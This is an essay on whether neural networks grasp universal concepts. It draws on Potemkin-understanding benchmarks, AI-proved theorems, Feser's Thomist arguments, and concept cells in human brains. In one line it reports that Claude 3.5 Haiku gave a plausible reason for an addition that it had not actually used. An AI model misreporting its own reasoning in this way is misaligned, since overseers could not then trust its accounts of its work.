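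$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

The guarantee covers only the interpretations in $F_h$. A model might interpret the concept in a way that no person would, pass the exam, and then misapply the concept elsewhere. School tests of addition work because children who get the ordinary sums right don't turn out to mean Kripke's "quus" instead of "plus", but we have no such assurance about networks.

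Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example, and equally often when asked to edit one. They also got about 27 per cent of questions wrong when sorting examples from non-examples, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

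Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that people wouldn't make, but they didn't measure how often people who know the definition fail the same tasks. That comparison would have helped, because people also fail to apply concepts they can define. Economists who can define the sunk cost fallacy still sit through bad films because they paid for the ticket, and many people can define iambic pentameter but can't write a line of it.

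The best evidence about newer models is Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, which brings the idea to ARC. Besides solving a puzzle, a model had to

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it;
- make up a pair of its own;
- repair a pair that breaks the rule;
- work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right grid for 84 to 89 per cent of the original ARC puzzles, but passed all five extra tests on only about 47, 38 and 58 per cent of them, respectively. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote by hand, no model passed all five tests more than 8 per cent of the time.

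Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a solver that passes each of five independent tests 80 per cent of the time will pass all five only 33 per cent of the time. The models also mostly ran on low reasoning settings, and no formal study measured how people do. Even so, the failures were real. GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted 47 per cent of the human-made mistakes in the new puzzles. When it was tested ten more times with fresh grids on each of 20 puzzles it had fully passed, it failed at least once on 15.

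Beger and colleagues also report that when a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong, the wrong answer matched its program's output only 21 per cent of the time. They take this as direct evidence of Potemkin understanding. The figure is less informative than it looks, because a wrong answer can match a program's output only where that output is also wrong. The relevant measure is how often a model with a correct program makes mistakes at all, and the low pass rates suggest that this happened a lot.

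Potemkin failures therefore lasted at least into the models of early 2026. GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer and much stronger, and they might do better on the same tests. High ARC scores can't show whether they would, because Beger and colleagues found a gap between ARC scores and other measures.

### Kripke's puzzle as a way to test models

Training and testing both use finitely many cases. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (October 2026) concludes that a good score on unfamiliar cases can't by itself show that a model has learned a rule, because those cases only slightly extend a finite list. It proposes testing two abilities that let people go beyond such a list: abstraction, which here means replacing particular numbers with variables, and recursion, which means repeatedly applying a step to its own result.

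The test of abstraction uses pairs of word problems with the same structure. In one, a woman has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. A model should turn this into

$$f(a,b,c,d) = (a - b - c) \times d$$

and then use its own formula on a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for 17 dollars each. The right answer is 205 × 17 = 3,485.

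Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 92 and 90 per cent when they could solve the second problem directly, but 87 and 72 per cent when they had to use their own formulas. The ordinary score had hidden a real difference between them. With the largest numbers, Qwen3-32B's score fell to 44 per cent, although its formulas were about as good as before.

In the recursion test, the prompt gave a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit. Qwen3-32B gave the right sum for 90 of 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, but it followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of those cases. With 35-digit numbers, it was right 39 per cent of the time.

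These tests catch things that an ordinary exam misses, but they don't answer Kripke's sceptic, who can always place the exception beyond the longest sum tested. The prompt also specified which quantities to replace with letters, so people had already done part of the abstracting. Someone who multiplies large numbers badly in her head doesn't lack the concept of multiplication. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* allows for this by distinguishing a gradual decline, which could come from limited memory, from a sudden collapse, which suggests there was no general rule. The distinction seems sensible, but the ten models in the study were fairly small, so a collapse in them shows little about the best models.

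### Theorems that nobody had proved

Mathematics offers the strongest behavioural evidence that networks can handle general concepts, because a new theorem isn't in the training text and usually covers infinitely many cases.

One example is the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did badly at ARC's games until it could keep its reasoning, solved it, as OpenAI noted in the same article. The conjecture concerns any network of towns and roads in which closing a single road never cuts a town off from the others. It says that you can always choose a set of round trips so that every road belongs to exactly two of them. If the towns and roads are the corners and edges of a cube, the outlines of its six faces work, because each edge borders two faces. Most networks don't have faces, and a proof has to work for all of them.

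A more abstract example is the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that turns vectors into vectors and preserves addition and scaling. For example, the operator that turns (x, y) into (2x, 3y) moves (5, 0) to (10, 0). It keeps every vector on the horizontal axis on that axis, so mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace. Every operator on vectors with two or more complex coordinates has a line like this, as long as the number of coordinates is finite.

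With infinitely many coordinates, an operator may leave no line in place. The shift operator, which turns (a, b, c, …) into (0, a, b, …), is an example. It does have larger invariant subspaces, such as the set of all vectors that start with 0, since they still start with 0 after the shift. For decades mathematicians asked whether every bounded operator (one that never stretches a vector by more than some fixed factor) on the standard infinite-dimensional space has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the zero vector alone.

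On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page proof, signed by its model Claude, that resolves the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

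For the operator in this counterexample to have no such subspace, applying it repeatedly to any nonzero vector must produce vectors whose combinations come as close as you like to every point in the space. Nobody can check this one vector at a time, so the proof has to use only what all nonzero vectors have in common, as a geometer does when proving something about an arbitrary triangle. Lopes's complaint that an image classifier has no output that amounts to "every" doesn't apply to a system that can reason this way.

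Block's lookup table couldn't have produced the proof either, because its programmers could only copy proofs that somebody already had. Blind search is also a poor explanation, because five pages contain at least a thousand tokens, and with only ten options for each there would be 10<sup>1000</sup> texts to try. Something in the network must have guided it toward steps that follow from one another. A quus-like misunderstanding of "closed" or "subspace" would probably also have produced a step that the proof checkers rejected.

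These successes are not isolated. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, on the forum LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, which suggests that AI is not mainly good at finding counterexamples.

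Defenders of the difference-in-kind view can still say that producing a valid proof doesn't require understanding what the proof is about. But they can no longer cite new mathematics as something that only a grasp of universals makes possible. The evidence also gives the functional view limited support, since we can infer little from a system's success in mathematics about whether it has the concept of a coconut.

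### Using old concepts and making new ones

The same models do much worse at research that doesn't aim at a proof. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

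A month earlier, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI had asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, so a model able to settle a famous conjecture fell well short of a recent piece of ordinary engineering research.

This is good evidence of a weakness, but most of it isn't evidence that the models lack universal concepts. Applying a concept to a new case is reusing an existing idea, and most people who have the concept of a triangle never invent a concept of their own. The models' trouble picking out key findings is more relevant, because "important result" is also a general concept, and they seem to apply it badly when nobody has spelled out what would count.

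The sociologist of science Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, thinks such results are explained by a difference between mathematics and research. He says computers do well in closed domains, such as chess, mathematical problems and even protein folding, where everyone already agrees on the objects and the rules. BACON, a program said in the 1980s to have rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, started from data that already fitted them, whereas Kepler had to decide what to look for and what to count as a result.

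Collins argues that scientists make such decisions as members of a group, and that knowledge is found in groups. English, for example, belongs to the people who speak it, and no single speaker controls how it changes. A person absorbs a group's knowledge by living in it. Collins says language models imitate members of such groups very well because they have the record of how the members talk. But no such record exists yet at the frontier of a science, where scientists have to work out new language together.

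Collins's argument fits the pattern of success in mathematics and failure in open-ended research fairly well. It fits ARC-AGI-3 less well, because the player isn't told a game's rules or goal, though the designers fixed both in advance. The argument doesn't support a difference in kind, because Collins sets consciousness aside, asks only whether a machine could mimic a member of the group, and answers "Not yet".

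Collins's claim about new language may also be testable. Mathematicians are now reading, simplifying and extending proofs that models found, and they may start to use definitions that first appeared in those proofs. Collins could reply that it was the mathematicians who made those definitions part of their language. That reply would be weaker if a model also contributed arguments about how to use the definitions, and those arguments sometimes changed the mathematicians' minds.

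## What observation could count for or against either view?

Collins's claim about scientific language is testable because he names something that models can't yet do. The difference-in-kind view is harder to test because its strong form is only a claim about what thinking is, though a weaker form also includes a prediction about what machines will fail to do.

### What each view predicts

On the strong form of the sceptical view, a machine could match every human answer and still grasp nothing, so no success would refute it. Readers of Feser's February 2026 post on AI still tried to get a prediction from him. One guessed that he expected limits on behaviour too, such as AI never making revolutionary mathematical discoveries without human help. Another asked him to name a behaviour that computers will never show because it requires intelligence. A defender of Feser replied that they were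 missing the point, because programming could never amount to thinking, however impressive the results. Ten months later, an AI model had settled the invariant subspace problem, which counts against the first reader's guess but not against the defender's claim.

Machines' mistakes can't support the strong form. Feser writes that AI programs reveal that they don't understand when they get nuances of meaning wrong. Suppose that a system that understands fails a tricky question 10 per cent of the time, and one that doesn't understand fails it 60 per cent of the time. A failure then favours "doesn't understand" by 6 to 1, but a pass favours "understands" by 90 to 40, or 2.25 to 1. Whatever the numbers, if failures count against understanding, passes count for it. Feser could consistently answer that the mistakes only illustrate a conclusion he reaches by argument, but then they add no support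 for that conclusion.

The weaker form predicts that networks will keep failing in some particular way, however they are trained. "No network will reliably notice when someone uses a familiar word in a new and mistaken way" is a testable version, because one network that reliably does this would refute it, while "Networks lack insight" is too vague to test. Failures support a testable prediction only gradually, since a later network might succeed. The rise in ARC scores during 2026 shows how quickly networks can improve on a task.

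The functional view predicts that any system with the right inner organisation will be fully competent with the concept. The clearest test would be a chip that copied a human brain's organisation in all the detail that functionalists think matters. If the copy worked as designed but never managed to reason about triangles, organisation wouldn't be enough. Without such a copy, functionalists can explain away any failure by saying the organisation was wrong. To avoid this, they have to say in advance what would show that a system lacks a concept. They might say that a system lacks the concept of a triangle if none of the states that respond to drawings of triangles affects its answers in geometry.

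### Five tests and the ways out of them

No test can settle what grasping a universal is, but some can separate the weaker claims.

| Test | A pass would show | A failure would show | Way out for the difference-in-kind view | Way out for the functional view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to cases outside the training distribution | The system has more than stored examples | Its rule is too narrow, or it applies the right rule badly | The training text contained similar cases | It ran out of memory |
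| Same answer for a drawing, a word and a translation | It responds to the kind and not to one appearance | It handles each format separately | People's captions and translations had already linked the formats | The link lies in a whole group of units, not in one |
| Changing one inner state changes every use of the concept | One state does the concept's work | Several mechanisms share the work, or researchers changed the wrong state | The state is only a phantasm | A concept can be spread over many states |
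| Detecting misuse of the concept | It can tell correct uses from incorrect ones | It can use the word without knowing its limits | It copied corrections that people had written | People miss mistakes too |
| Correct reasons for a judgment | It judged by the features that matter, if its stated reasons are the real ones | It was right by luck or by a shortcut, or it describes its own steps badly | Stating reasons only produces more text | People often misreport their reasons |

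Most of these ways of explaining away a result can be tested. A functionalist who blames memory can give the system notes and test it again, and a critic who suspects the training text can search it. The objection "It is only a phantasm" cannot be tested, because it fits every possible result.

For the third test, researchers should list the uses of the concept beforehand. Suppose they change a state so that a network treats triangles as squares. If it now outputs four sides and an angle sum of 360 degrees, one state serves both uses. If it outputs four sides but still gives an angle sum of 180 degrees, the network stores the two facts separately.

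A system's stated reasons are hard to test because it can give a good reason that it didn't use, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained its addition. It helps to give the system a rule and check its working. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* did this with yes-or-no geometry questions, such as whether three points lie on a line. Only two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, gave sound working for nearly all their correct answers.

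### The same tests for people

Anyone who uses these tests to deny that networks have concepts should be willing to apply them to people. People's behaviour is easy to test, but researchers can rarely record single neurons in a living human brain. They can do so when surgeons implant electrodes to find the source of a patient's epileptic seizures.

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, showed eight such patients pictures of people, buildings, animals and objects. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other pictures of Catwoman. The researchers recorded 993 units, each of them one neuron or a few that the electrode couldn't tell apart. Of these, 132 responded to at least one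 picture, 51 responded to varied pictures of the same thing, and 8 responded to both pictures of an individual and that individual's written name.

Neuroscientists call these concept cells, and later work has found many more. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports 314 units in 17 patients that each responded to exactly one picture. Of these, 86 also responded to the written name. In two of the three brain regions studied, the cells became more active when patients recalled the right part of a story, before any picture appeared. The response also seems stable. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025), 97 per cent of the neurons that responded to a person or place did so in the same way in two different stories.

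But Halle Berry is a particular, so a cell that responds to her is poor evidence about universals. Only 7 of the 51 units responded to animals, such as spiders and horses, or to food. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* (2024) describes a better example, a neuron that responded to the picture and smell of a banana and to the written word for it.

As with features in networks, it is hard to know whether a concept cell's label is right. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) describe a cell that responded to the actors Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in *Rocky* films. They think the patient's experience had linked the first two men. In a 2005 study, one unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera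 house, so the unit may have reflected that belief, or just the buildings' similar shapes. But shape can't explain why it also responded to the words "Sydney Opera".

Arithmetic comes closer to what the philosophers had in mind. In *Neuronal codes for arithmetic rule processing in the human brain*, Kutter, Boström and colleagues (2022) recorded 585 neurons while nine patients added and subtracted. The researchers trained a computer to tell the two operations apart from the neurons' activity when the instruction was a word, then tested it on trials with plus and minus signs, and also did the reverse. In the hippocampus, average accuracy was 73 per cent for addition and 69 per cent for subtraction, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the amygdala, it was no better than guessing. The patients themselves got 98.5 per cent of the sums right, so they clearly knew which operation to carry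 out. A weak signal in the part of a network that researchers examine is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks a concept.

Single neurons often respond differently to the same concept in different formats. *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers* (Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues, 2018) found that separate populations of neurons represent numbers of dots and numerals. *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* reports that most neurons in English-Spanish bilinguals responded differently in the two languages. But the distances between the words' neural representations were similar in both, so "cat" was near "dog" in either language. The study also found this arrangement in mBERT, a multilingual language model. It included only four patients, but if the finding holds, requiring a single unit to respond to a concept in every format would imply that people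 lack the concept of a cat.

The evidence from interventions is better for networks than for brains. Arruda and Quian Quiroga cite experiments in which magnetic pulses to the front of the temporal lobe briefly impaired healthy people's performance on tasks involving meaning, but not on other tasks. That is a much cruder change than swapping "small" for "hot" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

If a critic denies that networks have concepts because they fail a standard, and people fail it too, the critic can't credit people with concepts on other grounds without explaining why those grounds don't apply to networks. This objection doesn't show that networks have concepts.

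### Pigeons, bees and baboons

Aquinas thought that animals have senses, memory and phantasms but no intellect. If he was right, nothing they can do requires grasping a universal.

*Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* (2023) describes pigeons that saw one photograph and then another. Pecking the second photograph earned a reward if the two matched, and pecking a white square earned one if they didn't. The pigeons learned this and also did very well with photographs they had never seen. *Visual Discrimination Task in Guppies Using a Simultaneous Matching-to-Sample Procedure* (2025) mentions that several species, including bees, have succeeded at matching tasks. *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* (2020) reports that some neurons in the brains of two crows respond most to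 a particular number of items, and that some of these neurons do so whether the items appear together or one after another.

Baboons did worse on a harder task in *Testing semantic compositionality in baboons (Papio papio) through relearning and generalization* (2025). They preferred to match items by either colour or shape, and had to learn that a cue meant matching by the other. They showed no sign of generalising the rule.

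Failing a matching test may not mean that an animal lacks the concept. *Cognition of relational discovery* points out that crows, primates and infants sometimes fail to match by "same" and "different" even though they may be able to represent the relation, because they aren't inclined to pick it as the one that matters. The language models that chose "the second-smallest number" over "the one in the middle" may have had a similar problem.

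Pigeons can apply "same" to new pictures, so defenders of the difference-in-kind view must either accept that pigeons grasp a universal or deny that the same performance shows that a child does. Thomists would probably deny it and point to judgment instead, since no pigeon concludes that every triangle inscribed in a semicircle has a right angle. But language models produce proofs of such statements. Requiring both a pigeon's perception and a model's proofs wouldn't exclude machines for long, because a robot could have both.

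Functionalists can more easily allow that a pigeon has part of the concept of sameness, but they still have to say which parts of the concept's role the pigeon lacks and whether those parts are essential.

### Can anyone observe immaterial abstraction?

The tests so far examine competence and inner organisation. Defenders of the difference-in-kind view also believe that people have an immaterial power of abstraction, which raises the question of whether any observation shows people using it.

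Brain recordings don't count for or against either view, since Aquinas already expected thinking to depend on bodily phantasms. Feser's (2009) *Churchland on dualism, Part III* compares brain damage to smudging a chalk triangle, which makes it less triangular. On this account, concept cells presumably help produce phantasms. But similar states in a network would then be phantasms too, and we couldn't tell from the recordings which system had an intellect.

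Semantic dementia is harder to explain this way. As Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe it, people gradually lose their knowledge of what things are, while their fluency and their memory for events stay relatively intact. If the disease destroyed only images, one might expect memories of particular events to suffer at least as much as general knowledge. A Thomist can answer that it destroys only the images needed for the lost concepts. That may be true, but no one would have predicted it from Aquinas's account.

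Aquinas appealed to the fact that people notice themselves abstracting, or forming general ideas. But noticing a process doesn't reveal what carries it out. People noticed themselves thinking for thousands of years without learning from this that neurons were involved.

A more direct sign would be neurons that fired without a sufficient physical cause whenever someone grasped a universal. Feser doesn't predict this, because he says the soul is the form of the body and doesn't push on it as one billiard ball pushes another. On his view, a thought and the physiology that goes with it are two sides of one event. He therefore avoids a risky prediction, but there is also nothing for an instrument to detect.

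Feser relies on Ross's argument that denying determinate thought defeats itself. Anyone can check this argument by thinking it through, and it may well be sound. But to conclude that anything is immaterial, Feser also needs Ross's premise about physical processes, and he has no measurement to support that either.

### Is an untestable view empty?

The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or some observation could bear on it. The strong form of the difference-in-kind view looks meaningless by this standard, which is called verificationism. But verificationism fails its own standard, since it isn't true by definition and no observation seems to bear on it. Feser argues similarly that anyone who treats the Turing test as settling what intelligence *is* must rely on verificationism or on scientism, roughly the view that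 only science gives knowledge, and so must either refute themselves or beg the question.

Feser seems right that a claim can be worth discussing even if no experiment could refute it. He compares the case for an immaterial mind to Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. To attack that proof, critics had to look for a false premise or a bad step, and nobody asked whether it was the best explanation of the data. Feser invites critics to test his arguments the same way.

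The comparison also shows that the philosophical arguments lack an agreed standard for what counts as finding a mistake. Wiles's first version of the proof, from 1993, had a serious gap. When a referee's questions exposed it, Wiles accepted that it was a gap, and he repaired the proof the following year with Richard Taylor's help. Philosophers, by contrast, have disagreed for centuries about whether anything material can represent a universal.

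In Catholic World Report, Kurland proposes asking which principles explain the most. Experiments would then matter indirectly. Whenever researchers use a network's training and weights to explain how it generalises, they weaken the case for thinking that generalising needs an immaterial power. Feser won't accept that method for his own arguments, which he offers as proofs.

The functional view also has an untestable part. An experiment can show that a state does everything a concept does, but not that doing all this is the same as having one. In *Giving Dualism its Due*, Lycan rejects dualism but admits that the arguments for materialism fail too, and that he doesn't proportion his belief to the evidence. Functionalists therefore also need philosophical arguments for their definition of a concept. Even with that definition, they still have to examine each network to find out which concepts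 it has, and they can be wrong about any of them.
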